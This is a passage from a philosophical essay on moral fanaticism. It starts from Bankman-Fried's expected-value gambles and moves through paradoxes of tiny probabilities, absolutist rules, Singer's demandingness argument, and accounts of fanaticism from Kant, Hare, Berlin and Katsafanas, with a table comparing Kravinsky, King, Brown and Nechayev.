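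Bankman-Fried still maintains that the money was there. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction and sentence, and in September he asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. He argues in his petition that FTX was only temporarily short of cash and that customers have since been repaid with interest (The Block, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction*, 2026). The appeals court had relied on a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that a person can commit wire fraud without intending to cause a net economic loss. The government's response was due on 16 November, and observers expected the Court to decide by the end of 2026 whether to hear the case. He remains in prison and is projected to be released in 2044.

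Some of Bankman-Fried's bets did very well. He put $500 million into the AI company Anthropic, and FTX's administrators sold the stake for $1.34 billion. By November 2026 it would have been worth about $35 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall*. But the customers had not agreed to the bet, whatever its expected value. At the sentencing, Kaplan had already answered the argument that winnings excuse such bets by comparing Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins.

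### Was it moral reasoning or ordinary fraud?

The obvious rival explanation is that Bankman-Fried was a reckless businessman who stole, and that his philosophy had little to do with it. Many people have used clients' money to cover losses without any theory about social welfare. Commentators compared the case to Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme, which didn't depend on utilitarian beliefs.

Kaplan rejected the altruistic account, saying "The goal was power and influence" (quoted in The Nation's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Hallucinations of Grandeur*). Fortune (2024) reported that Bankman-Fried had made over $93 million in political donations and once gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president. Some of the missing money went on luxury property. White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* describes the judge's finding that he had lied on the stand at least three times, including about when he learned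 that Alameda had spent customers' deposits. After the collapse, he told a journalist that his support for regulation had been "just PR", which is a reason to doubt his other public statements.

But he probably believed what he said about risk. Offering to gamble the Earth was unlikely to improve his image, and he seems to have held the same view in private. Caroline Ellison, a former Alameda chief executive and former girlfriend, testified that he would happily flip a coin if one side destroyed the world and the other made it twice as good, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports that Kaplan called this way of thinking a "leitmotif" of his judgement of the case. The defence lawyer said that Bankman-Fried made decisions with maths rather than malice. The prosecutor replied that this was troubling, because he would do it again whenever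 the maths seemed to justify it.

These explanations overlap, because a person can use expected value to pursue anything. Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as weighing the downside of getting caught, multiplied by its probability, against the gain from getting away with it. Someone who wanted ever more power could have made the same calculation. So there is good evidence that Bankman-Fried thought in expected values, but much weaker evidence that he did so for the sake of others. BTC-ECHO's *Krypto-Comeback?* reports that he said in a November 2026 interview that he wanted to earn money to donate again after prison, but a sincere altruist and a man repairing his reputation could both say this.

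Risk neutrality also doesn't explain the theft by itself. A risk-neutral altruist who refused to steal would bet only their own fortune. Ordinary dishonesty is enough to explain why Bankman-Fried used other people's money. Risk neutrality more plausibly explains the size of his bets and why he saw no reason to stop when he was already worth billions.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* why it is surprisingly hard to find a theory of risk that avoids bets like these without having strange implications of its own. Nick Beckstead was running Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation in 2022.

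In one thought experiment, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and the person accepts because the trade seems good. The devil then offers 100 years at 99.8%, and keeps multiplying the years by ten while cutting the probability by a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 trades, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night. Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first.

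Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must accept at least one of these:

- Recklessness: for any guaranteed payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite payoff so large that the tiny chance of it is better.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the size of a payoff, however enormous, can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
- Intransitivity: one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

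The proof starts with a theory that isn't timid, so a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Enough slight drops will take the probability from 100% down to any level above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the final long shot is better than the original guarantee, so the theory is reckless.

Recklessness is nearly the same as expected-value fanaticism. A total utilitarian who ranks options by expected value and counts each additional happy life as equally valuable is therefore reckless about creating happy lives.

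Giving up transitivity doesn't help much in practice. Someone who thinks each trade is an improvement, and acts on that, still ends up with the worthless ticket, even if they can say afterwards that it is worse than the first ticket.

Timidity is more attractive, and the most natural way to get it is to put a bound on value, but timidity also has strange results. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Someone changes the prize so that it saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it fails and saves only 999. The new raffle is surely better. A second change multiplies the main prize by ten again and reduces the number saved after a failure to 998. After 1,000 such changes in total, a failure saves nobody, and there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people. If each change was an improvement, the final raffle must be better than the first. In some case of this kind,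 timid theories have to deny that the final raffle is better.

Timidity also makes choices depend on events that nobody involved can affect. Suppose that, on a timid theory, a 50.1% chance of a million happy lives is at least as good as a 50% chance of any larger number. Suppose also that a million happy people will live in a distant galaxy if a coin lands heads there, and none will if it lands tails. Someone on Earth can either take an overall 0.1% chance of creating a million happy people, which can only happen if the coin lands tails, or create a trillion if it lands heads. The second option looks far better, because it offers a million times as many lives at 500 times the probability. But counting the distant lives too, the choice is between a 50.1% chance of a million lives and a 50% chance of slightly more than a trillion, so on this theory the second option is no better.

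### Wilkinson's defence and the replies

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues from problems like these that we should accept the long shots. Wilkinson's main case, Dyson's Wager, is a choice between saving one life for certain and funding speculative physics research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful minds run on positronium, an exotic kind of matter. On expected value theory, the research is the better choice.

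That sounds absurd, but Wilkinson thinks the alternatives are worse. People who reject fanaticism have to turn down trades that seem clearly good. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings can depend on remote events, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. And they may refuse to prefer the long shot until they learn the truth about some uncertain matter, even though they know they would then prefer it whatever the truth was.

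One reply is that recklessness breaks rules that seem just as basic. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with a probability of one half, 4 with a probability of one quarter, 8 with a probability of one eighth, and so on without end. Each possible payout adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although every payout is finite. Someone with linear value would therefore swap any winnings, even a trillion units, for a new ticket to the gamble. This breaks the seemingly obvious rule that if one option is better than every possible result of another, it is better than the other option. A new ticket is better than every possible result of an identical ticket, but it can't be better than the identical ticket itself. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory has a gamble of this kind, unless it gives up the even more basic principle that an option is at least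 as good as another if it never turns out worse.

Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. The simplest version fails because almost any outcome can be divided into many unlikely ones. Ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cutoff, and someone who ignored them all would see no value in those years. A better version ignores only the unusually good and unusually bad ends of the range of outcomes. But on this version, creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the cutoff is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

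People who defend long shots can answer that human intuition is unreliable about enormous numbers. That is fair, but the probabilities of real long shots are unreliable too. A person who calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the future has probably made an error, and the chance of an error is usually much larger than one in a billion. This doesn't refute Wilkinson, whose argument concerns what to prefer when the probabilities are known, but it gives people with enormous goals a good reason to distrust their arithmetic before they sacrifice anything certain.

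### Absolute rules and uncertain facts

People can also give a moral aim unlimited weight by treating a rule as absolute, without calculating expected values. Suppose a rule forbids killing an innocent person, however many lives the killing would save. The rule is clear enough when everyone knows who is innocent, but in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith ask what it implies when nobody is sure.

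In their main example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop it is to shoot the skier. The rule allows the shot if the skier means to kill them, but prohibits it if the skier is innocent. How likely must it be that the skier is innocent before the prohibition applies?

If an absolute rule against killing the innocent forbids any act that has some chance of breaking it, nobody may ever shoot, even when the chance that the target is innocent is one in a billion. A similar rule against punishing the innocent would require closing every prison, since no trial removes all doubt. If another absolute rule forbids leaving people to die when a permissible act could save them, not shooting also risks breaking a rule, so no option is allowed.

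The natural alternative is a threshold, such as applying the rule only when the chance of killing an innocent person is above 5%. Suppose two skiers are on separate slopes, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is allowed, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so shooting both is forbidden. With 20 skiers the chance is about 56%, though each shot is still allowed on its own. The rule also forbids using a single explosive to stop both of the original skiers, although it would allow two separate bullets with the same effect.

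A defender of absolute rules could apply the threshold to each potential victim separately. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, so both the bullets and the explosive are allowed. This restores consistency but doesn't limit the total harm. The rule would allow a thousand such shootings, which would kill about 40 innocent people on average. Yet it would forbid a single shot with a 5.1% chance of killing an innocent person, even to save a million others.

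Counting all the risks a person takes over a lifetime would limit the total risk. But then whether a guard may shoot today depends on how many people the guard shot in previous years. Alternatively, the objection to killing could grow stronger as innocence becomes more likely. If its strength is finite, saving enough lives will outweigh it and the rule is no longer absolute. Making it infinite means that any chance of innocence again forbids the shot.

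An absolute rule that only limits a person's own acts tends to paralyze them. But an absolute goal of ridding the world of some evil requires them to act as long as any chance of that evil remains. The leader who ordered purge after purge to remove the last possible traitor was applying the "any chance" standard to such a goal.

### Infinite reward and punishment

A promise of infinite reward has much the same effect as an absolute rule. In Pascal's wager, the French philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should seek belief in God because eternal happiness outweighs anything they could lose. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value. Subtracting any finite loss, even the loss of a city, leaves the expected value infinite.

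Beckstead and Thomas show, without relying on expected value theory, that a reckless person will almost inevitably prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite guarantee. They call this infinity obsession. Suppose the choice is between a million happy years for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of living happily forever. A reckless person would give up the million years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous but finite happy lifespan. Living happily forever is better still, so they would also give up the million years for the same chance of that.

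Ordinary evidence then has almost no effect on the choice. If the probability of paradise falls from 1% to one in a trillion, the infinitely obsessed person still prefers that chance to any finite reward. Only proof that paradise is impossible would change that. A person full of doubt can therefore make the same sacrifices as someone who is certain.

Infinite punishment can justify cruelty in the same way. Suppose a persecutor believes that torture has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a heretic from eternal torment. The heretic's pain is finite, so on this reasoning the torture is worthwhile, and even kind. Followers may reject a large finite reward as too unlikely or not worth the sacrifice, but a leader who promises an infinite reward only needs them not to rule it out.

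Simple expected value theory also can't rank some options that involve infinite rewards. If one policy gives a 1% chance of infinite reward and another gives a 1.0001% chance but kills a million people, both have infinite expected value. The obvious fix is to choose the policy with the higher probability of infinite reward, which here means killing a million people for an extra one-in-a-million chance. But someone following this rule may also think there is some chance of eternal punishment for murder. Their choice then depends entirely on which infinite outcome they think is more likely, so a doctrine that threatens hell for cruelty could restrain them more than any finite penalty.

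Billions of people believe in an eternal reward, and most of them still keep jobs, save for retirement and take holidays. Either they don't multiply the probability of the reward by an infinite value, or they follow a religion in which an ordinary decent life is the best way to earn it.

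## What separates a demanding morality from a fanatical one?

A person can conclude, without believing in heaven, that they are morally obliged to give away nearly everything they own. By November 1971, war, poverty and a cyclone had left at least nine million refugees from East Bengal without enough food or shelter. The philosopher Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries were acting wrongly when they bought new clothes with money that could have kept those refugees alive. Acting on this conclusion would take over most people's lives, yet it seems odd to group Singer with an inquisitor, and explaining why is harder than it looks.

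### One pond after another

Singer starts from the mild-sounding principle that people who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. Someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter much less than a life. Singer argues that distance makes no difference, since relief workers can carry help to Bengal. The passer-by also has the same duty if other adults are standing around the pond doing nothing. Giving to famine relief is therefore a duty, and someone who buys a smart coat instead has done wrong.

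In the usual thought experiment, a pond holds one drowning child, but the poor still need help after each gift. The study guide *Peter Singer’s ‘Famine, Affluence, and Morality’* suggests that a better comparison is an endless line of ponds, each with a child you could save if you only got your clothes muddy.

Singer accepts that, on the strong version of the principle, people should give until the next gift would hurt them as much as it helped someone else. Suppose the value of an income is its natural logarithm, so that an extra dollar is worth 1/x to someone who has x dollars a year. A donor on $60,000 then loses a hundredth as much from giving a dollar as a refugee on $600 gains from receiving it. If the donor's income falls to $6,000, the next dollar still does ten times as much good as harm. As long as there are enough refugees on $600, the donor would have to keep giving until their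 own income is also $600.

Singer also offers a moderate version, which requires people to give up only what isn't morally significant. Repeated sacrifices are also a problem for this version. One second of life is trivial, the study guide points out, but someone who keeps giving up seconds eventually gives up a whole life. Its solution is to ask whether a sacrifice is part of a pattern that adds up to something significant. Read that way, the moderate version leaves room for children, friends and a serious hobby, although most people would still have to give far more than they do. Singer thinks it makes the duty too easy to avoid.

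Even the strong version has a stopping point, though a single donor will probably never reach it. If nobody were in misery that others could prevent, nobody would have to give anything, and each person has to give less as others give more. Keeping the Bengal refugees alive for a year would have cost about £464 million, while Britain had already spent more than £275 million on its share of the Concorde airliner. The rich countries together could have met the need quite easily. The demand looks endless to one donor because one person can meet so little of the need, but this is different from having a goal that no amount of money could satisfy.

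### A life of one's own

Many philosophers have thought that something must be wrong with a morality that leaves so little room for anything else. Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), imagined an unemployed chemist called George, who has a family to feed and opposes chemical weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do more harm, so a utilitarian would tell George to accept.

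Williams objects mainly to how the utilitarian treats George's convictions, and less to how much George has to give up. The utilitarian counts these convictions as one more set of preferences, which George must drop whenever other people's plans change the total. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and the commitments central to that person's life. But persecuting heretics can be such a commitment. An inquisitor who gave it up because the utilitarian calculation went against it would lose integrity in Williams's sense, and everyone else would be better off. So the argument supports George only if there is a further reason to think his commitments deserve protection.

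Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982) defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and considers what such a person would be like to know. The saint has no time to read novels, play the oboe or improve a backhand, and can't enjoy a cruel joke. Wolf thought most of us have good reasons not to want to be a saint or to have one as a best friend, though she did not accuse saints of doing anything wrong. She concluded that moral goodness is not the only standard for a good life. Her saint is patient and slow to think badly of anyone, so the saint resembles the fanatic mostly in letting one goal crowd out everything else.

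Samuel Scheffler tried to turn the complaint into a rule. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he proposed that people may give their own interests more weight than other people's, up to some multiple M. With the incomes above, a donor may stop giving once M times the donor's loss from giving the next dollar is greater than the refugee's gain, which happens when the donor's income falls to $600 × M. If M is 10, the donor may stop at $6,000, and if M is 50, at $30,000. Scheffler also allows people to keep giving beyond that point.

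Shelly Kagan pointed out that this permission covers taking from people as well as refusing to give to them. If M is again 50, it lets someone on $20,000 a year steal a dollar from a refugee. The dollar is worth 1/20,000 to the thief, which the multiplier raises to 1/400, more than the 1/600 the refugee loses. A defender could restrict the permission to cases of not helping, but that requires a moral difference between harming people and failing to help them, and Scheffler had argued that nobody had given a good reason for one.

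In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan defended the demanding view directly. Nearly everyone agrees that there is some reason to prevent suffering. People who think they may ignore that reason when acting on it requires too much sacrifice need to explain why avoiding sacrifice doesn't also excuse harming others, and Kagan found no explanation that worked. Most of us feel that morality can't require so much sacrifice, but Kagan thought we would be far more willing to make it if we pictured distant suffering vividly. The study guide makes a similar point about the pond, that a child doesn't become more important because we can see them.

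Kagan's case against special permissions seems to me strong only if one already distrusts intuition, so it is unlikely to settle the matter.

Readers who trust their intuitions about cases will keep the permissions. Kagan also rejected side constraints because, he argued, nobody had justified them either. He called a person who accepts neither permissions nor constraints "the extremist". The extremist would have to give away a fortune to save strangers, and to kill one stranger if that were the only way to save five.

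### The utility monster

The demand then falls on people who never agreed to it. Robert Nozick illustrated this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the utility monster, a creature that gets far more pleasure from everything than anyone else does. If an apple gives an ordinary person one unit of pleasure and the monster 100, a utilitarian who wants to maximize total pleasure must give the monster the apple. The same reasoning applies to every other apple, and it would require sacrificing people too if the monster got enough pleasure from eating them.

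This result requires the monster's enjoyment to be great and to stay strong as it consumes more. Suppose there are 100 ordinary people and 200 apples to divide among them and the monster. If pleasure is linear, the monster gets all 200. If it is logarithmic, so that x apples are worth ln x to an ordinary person and 100 ln x to the monster, total pleasure is greatest when the monster gets 100 apples and everyone else gets one. With 10,000 ordinary people, the monster's share falls to about 1%. As with the altruist's budget, the outcome depends on how slowly the returns diminish.

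Derek Parfit replied that nobody can really imagine a being whose life is worth millions of ordinary lives, so we shouldn't trust our reaction to the example. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have since argued that digital minds might one day turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than humans can, which would make the example less far-fetched. Non-utilitarians can face a version of the problem too. Someone who always helps the worst-off person has to give everything to a miserable creature that hardly benefits, at least until everyone else is nearly as miserable.

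A cause can play the same role as the utility monster. If followers believe that the nation's glory matters a million times more than any citizen and can always increase, they will sacrifice citizens to it for the same reason a utilitarian would feed people to the monster. But the utilitarian still counts the harm to each person eaten, and would stop if the monster enjoyed eating them less. Many fanatics don't seem to count the victims at all, and philosophers have offered several explanations of why.

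### Kant and the private revelation

Immanuel Kant faulted fanatics for what they claim to know. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he described fanaticism in general as a deliberate overstepping of the limits of human reason. He thought that people can know only things they could experience. Fanatics claim direct contact with something beyond those limits, such as the will of God, and treat it as authority for what they do.

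Katsafanas's *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* explains how Kant distinguished fanaticism from mere enthusiasm. A football fan who riots after a match has let a passion get out of hand, and will probably admit it later. A fanatic also has a justification for the passion, one that nobody else can check. Because the fanatic's belief doesn't rest on shared evidence, such evidence can't count against it.

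Katsafanas's example is Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer and mail carrier whose case a Boston medical journal described in 1880. Freeman believed that God was testing him as He had tested Abraham, and stabbed his young daughter to death. He told his neighbours that she would rise on the third day. When she didn't, he was untroubled, because he thought "day" in scripture could mean any length of time. He reasoned quite cleverly about everything except his belief that God was testing him.

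But plenty of harmless people share this failing. Kant counted Taoists who meditate in dark rooms among the fanatics. Katsafanas mentions Pope Francis, who held that the revealed truths of the faith were not negotiable and who also preached tolerance. Katsafanas calls such a person a true believer, someone who is strongly committed to an ideal, unwilling to question it, and convinced that it has support from beyond ordinary reasoning. Kant's account explains why argument doesn't stop a fanatic, but not why the fanatic lacks a true believer's other restraints, such as a horror of hurting people.

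### Hare's willing victim

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, thought the logic of the word "ought" could refute most people who trample on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* sets out the argument with three people. A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to imprison their debtors. If B says "I ought to put A in prison", B is committed to the same judgement about every similar case, including the one where B is the debtor. B doesn't want to go to prison, so B can't sincerely make the judgement.

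The argument turns B's own interests against B, so it fails against someone who cares more about an ideal than about those interests. The chief example in *Toleration and Fanaticism* (Hare, 1963) is a Nazi who wants to exterminate Jews. Most Nazis who discovered that their own parents were Jewish would presumably look for a reason to make an exception, but a real fanatic would agree that he and his family should go to the gas chambers.

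Hare thought there were very few real fanatics. In a 1966 lecture in New Zealand, reported in the newspaper article *Ideas Endangering Peace* (Papers Past), he said that no argument could compel a real fanatic, but that the greater danger came from entire nations that adopted fanatical policies through propaganda. He thought most of their citizens could see through those policies if somebody helped them consider the parts separately.

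Other philosophers were bothered that Hare had left the fanatic unrefuted. *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?* (1977) observes that, on Hare's view, nothing in logic prevents anybody from becoming a fanatic. Hare later tried to solve this problem by treating ideals as preferences. On this revised view, a moral judgement must weigh everyone's preferences by their strength, and people who let their own ideals override others' stronger preferences are egoists of a kind.

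This brings back the problem of the utility monster. Suppose one man's wish to live has a strength of 1,000, and 10,000 fanatics each want him dead with a strength of 1. Together, their wishes outweigh his by ten to one. Hare could answer that real hatreds are rarely so widespread and intense compared with the harm to their victims. That is probably true, but the victim's safety then depends on how many fanatics there happen to be and how strongly they want him dead.

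The fanatic Hare described in 1963 is still a useful figure because he passes the test that hypocrites fail, which shows that consistency and self-sacrifice don't protect against atrocity. Hare describes a person without limits precisely, but he doesn't explain how anyone comes to have an overriding ideal.

### Berlin's perfect omelette

Isaiah Berlin's *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) traces fanaticism to the belief in a final solution, a perfect arrangement of society in which all good things fit together. If such an arrangement would make humanity just, happy and creative forever, no sacrifice could be too great to achieve it. A leader who believes this will sacrifice thousands of people, or millions if necessary, and think anyone who objects is shortsighted or wicked.

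The reasoning resembles the wager on an infinite reward, with a perfect society on Earth in place of heaven. Berlin rejects it by arguing that utopia is impossible, not just unlikely. More liberty often means less equality, and more justice can mean less mercy, so nobody could have all of them in full even in theory. If utopia were only unlikely, a reckless person would still take the chance. In a later message that Schneiderman (2014) reproduces, Berlin wrote that in pursuit of the single ideal "eggs are broken, but the omelette is not in sight".

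Berlin also thought that success would not last. A passage quoted by Philosophy Break describes children who have the freedom and wealth their grandparents longed for, but who face new problems created by the old solutions. A movement that promised to stop once it had solved every problem would therefore continue indefinitely.

How much this explains depends on the movement. It fits revolutionaries who expect history to end well. The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* presents it as one of the main motives for Berlin's defence of individual liberty. But Berlin went too far in saying that the search for a single ideal "invariably leads to coercion", because many monks and some utopian communes have searched for one while leaving their neighbours alone. The account also doesn't cover people like Freeman, who expected no perfect society, or a sect that will kill for one hill. Believing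 that values conflict doesn't make a person gentle either, since a ruler may agree that liberty and order can't both be had in full and choose order.

### Katsafanas and the fragile self

Some fanatics seem unwilling to consider any trade-off, however small the gain. Katsafanas starts from this refusal in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*. The fanatic holds at least one sacred value, a term Katsafanas defines more strictly than usual. The holder refuses to trade the value away, thinks it wrong even to contemplate doing so, and would keep it regardless of how any argument about its justification turned out.

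That doesn't yet make anyone dangerous. Catholic teaching treats innocent human life as sacred and concludes that nobody may deliberately kill an innocent person, so a sacred value can itself be a side constraint. On Katsafanas's account, a fanatic combines the value with three other things:

- Without the value, the fanatic would lose all sense of who they are.
- The value itself seems to be in danger when people don't accept it.
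- The fanatic identifies with a group that is devoted to the value.

Someone who wants to preserve a forest has a practical reason to want others to care about it, since they might otherwise cut it down. Katsafanas, by contrast, describes people who think that disagreement itself lowers a value's standing, even if it changes nothing else. His example is someone who opposes same-sex marriage because he thinks it will make traditional marriage less sacred, though he doesn't expect it to prevent a single traditional wedding. Amish communities also hold strict values, but they don't need the rest of the country to share them.

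Once these conditions hold, dissent anywhere threatens the value, the group and ultimately the fanatic's own identity. Because the value never rested on argument, arguing with dissenters doesn't help, and the fanatic has to silence or remove them. This may also explain some zero-tolerance goals, since the value is safe only when everyone accepts it. *Fear, Fanaticism, and Fragile Identities* (2023) adds that the hostility can turn on members of the fanatic's own group and on the fanatic's own doubts.

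Katsafanas claims only that these traits dispose people to violence, and the content of a value can counteract that disposition. Someone who treats freedom from coercion as sacred, for example, can't wholeheartedly force others to accept it. In other cases the content hardly seems to matter, as with an American neo-Nazi Katsafanas cites, who converted to Islam and, in 2017, killed two neo-Nazi roommates.

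A few striking cases are weak evidence for a general claim about people's sense of self, and there is a risk of inferring that someone's sense of self is fragile from the violence that this fragility is supposed to explain. Other philosophers also dispute parts of the account. Tanesini, for example, agrees that fanatics see their values as under threat but denies that fanaticism is necessarily a failure of reason.

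Katsafanas and Berlin both explain why fanatics lack limits, while Kant and Hare mainly describe people who lack them. Berlin explains why someone who weighs the sacrifices a goal requires might accept any sacrifice, and Katsafanas explains why someone might refuse to weigh them. Katsafanas's account covers more cases because it doesn't require the fanatic to expect paradise, or even victory.

### Four people and four possible lines

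An outsider could plausibly tell a demanding morality from a fanatical one by asking four questions: who bears the burden, whether side constraints hold, whether the movement or person allows doubt, and whether other people's aims count. The table applies these questions to four people who gave up a great deal for a moral cause.

| Person | Who bears the cost? | Do constraints hold? | Is doubt allowed? | Do other people's aims count? |
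|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zell Kravinsky, donor | Mostly himself, partly his family | Yes | Yes, about the sums | Yes |
| Martin Luther King Jr. | Himself, his marchers and some businesses | Yes | Yes, about methods | Yes, including opponents' |
| John Brown, abolitionist | Himself, his sons and the people he killed | In part | Very little | Those of enslaved people |
| Sergei Nechayev, revolutionary | Himself, his comrades and his enemies | No | No | No |

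Kravinsky, an American property investor, gave away most of his fortune of about $45 million and in 2003 gave a kidney to a stranger. He put the risk of dying from the operation at one in 4,000, and reasoned that refusing would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times the stranger's. He comes about as close as anyone to living by Singer's strong principle. His wife opposed the operation, so even his self-sacrifice placed some of the burden on people who hadn't chosen it.

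Self-sacrifice is a poor test for telling a demanding morality from a fanatical one. Nechayev's *Catechism of a Revolutionary* (1869) describes the revolutionary as a doomed man with no property, no attachments and not even a name, which is a harsher life than Kravinsky's. Campaigns that place no burden on other people also rarely change much. King's boycotts hurt shopkeepers, and in Birmingham in 1963 his movement sent schoolchildren to march against police who used dogs and fire hoses on them. It helps to ask whether the people who bear the burden have agreed to it, but no reformer can require everyone's agreement. Slaveholders, for example, did not consent to emancipation, and they had no right to what they lost.

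Ranking the four by the constraints they accept gives roughly the order most people would choose. King refused to use violence even when his opponents did. Brown and his men dragged five supporters of slavery from their homes in Kansas in 1856 and hacked them to death with swords, but they released others after questioning them and spared a boy of sixteen when his mother begged them to. In Nechayev's catechism, whatever helps the revolution is moral, which leaves him with no constraints. One difficulty with this test is that an absolute ban on killing would condemn the Union army, which did more than Brown to end slavery. Another is that Kagan rejects constraints altogether, yet nobody needs to fear him, because he still weighs every victim's loss. He would need an overwhelming justification for killing an innocent person, and such justifications are very rare in real life.

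How someone responds to other people's doubts is a better sign of fanaticism than whether they have doubts themselves. The John Templeton Foundation's *Devotion Without Fanaticism* distinguishes devotion, which leaves room for reflection and change, from fanaticism, which shuts them out. But certainty alone does not make someone a fanatic. King had no serious doubt that segregation was wrong, and would not have been a better person for having some. Katsafanas is equally sure that the Earth is round. King's colleagues constantly argued with him about tactics. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass told Brown that his planned raid on the federal armory at Harpers Ferry was a trap. They parted as friends, and Brown went ahead with the raid in 1859 and failed. When a student called Ivan Ivanov challenged Nechayev's authority, Nechayev and his followers murdered him.

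The test of whether other people's aims count separates Nechayev most clearly from the rest. His catechism treats less committed comrades as capital for the revolutionary to spend. King wanted his opponents to end up as fellow citizens and tried to persuade them. The test has to consider aims as people themselves see them. A persecutor who tortures heretics to save them from hell can think he is serving their interests, but only because he ignores what they want.

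Counting people's aims doesn't protect those people if others' aims can outweigh theirs, as the utility monster shows. Constraints do protect them, but someone who cares about no one can obey a fixed list of constraints and still find cruel things to do that the list doesn't forbid. These two safeguards account for most of the difference between a demanding morality and a fanatical one, and they work best together. King and Kravinsky had both, and Nechayev had neither.

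Brown is the hard case. Katsafanas calls him a fanatic with a just cause. He had some constraints, and he cared intensely about the aims of people whom most of his countrymen ignored. His goal was also satiable. If every enslaved person in the country had been freed, Brown would have had no reason to raid another armory for that cause. Nechayev's catechism, by contrast, called for total destruction and left later generations to decide what to build.

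### A name the comfortable give to reformers

People who benefit from an injustice have a motive to call its opponents fanatics. In 1836 John C. Calhoun told the US Senate that abolitionists were waging "a war of religious and political fanaticism". The British abolitionist William Wilberforce had answered a similar charge in 1816, saying that if feeling for the suffering of others made him a fanatic, he was one of the most incurable fanatics at large. When critics called Martin Luther King Jr. an extremist, he replied in his letter from Birmingham jail that the question was what kind of extremist to be.

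The label has also helped to justify killing. Martin Luther called rebellious German peasants mad dogs in 1525 and urged people to "smite, slay and stab" them. About 100,000 peasants died in the revolt. The philosopher Justin Steinberg, whose work Katsafanas summarises, argues that in early modern Europe the clergy who complained about fanatics were often less tolerant than the fanatics.

What looks extreme also depends on what other people do. Singer remarks that where people think a rich man generous for giving 5% of his income to famine relief, a proposal that he give half will sound absurd. The same proposal might sound stingy in a society that did not accept anyone having more than enough while others had too little. Thomas Aquinas, who was not a radical, taught that whatever a man has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor.

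All this is a good reason to distrust the word, but the four questions can be put to the accusers too. Calhoun does worse on them than most of the people he accused. The system he defended harmed more than two million enslaved people, who had not agreed to it and whose aims did not count. The question about doubt also counts against slavery's defenders, because the House of Representatives adopted a rule in 1836 to set aside petitions against slavery without debating them.

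The line about constraints is the most likely to favour comfortable people, because they usually write the rules. People who helped slaves escape broke the law and violated what it called property. To be useful here, the constraints have to protect people from violence and cruelty, whatever the local law says about ownership.

The philosopher Quassim Cassam defines fanatics as people with perverted ideals, which avoids insulting good reformers. On that definition, calling Brown a fanatic would mean condemning the abolition of slavery. But two sides then can't agree about who is a fanatic until they agree about who is right, which is usually what they are fighting over. Katsafanas prefers to treat fanaticism like stubbornness, which people can show in a good cause or a bad one. A person can then think that Brown was right about slavery and still ask whether he should have killed those five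 men in Kansas.

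## Are people's moral desires harder to satisfy than their selfish ones?

Several writers on the long-term future think moral desires are generally harder to satisfy than selfish ones, because people soon have enough for themselves but can always find another moral use for whatever is left over. Zell Kravinsky, for example, could never have run out of strangers to help, though some moral goals, such as John Brown's goal of ending slavery, can be fully achieved. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues draw the general claim from Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, which is mostly about when a powerful AI would cooperate with people and when it would attack them. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the more careful claim that the returns to selfish spending usually fall fast, while the returns to altruistic spending fall more slowly,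 and for some people not at all.

If people's moral desires are harder to satisfy than their selfish ones, we should expect people who grow much richer to spend a growing share of their money on moral goals. Whether this does good or harm depends on the goals.

### Galaxies that nobody needs

Suppose people could reach a billion galaxies. An egoist who would be comfortable in one of them gains nothing from the rest, but a total utilitarian who thinks each galaxy could hold equally many happy lives would see settling only one as losing 99.9999999% of the possible value. Forethought points out that if most people wanted only a pleasant, familiar utopia, they could have the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

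The example pairs a very modest selfish desire with nearly the most ambitious moral one, so it can't show whether people's moral desires are generally harder to satisfy. Comparing an egoist who wants to collect galaxies with a churchwarden who wants the church roof mended would give the opposite result.

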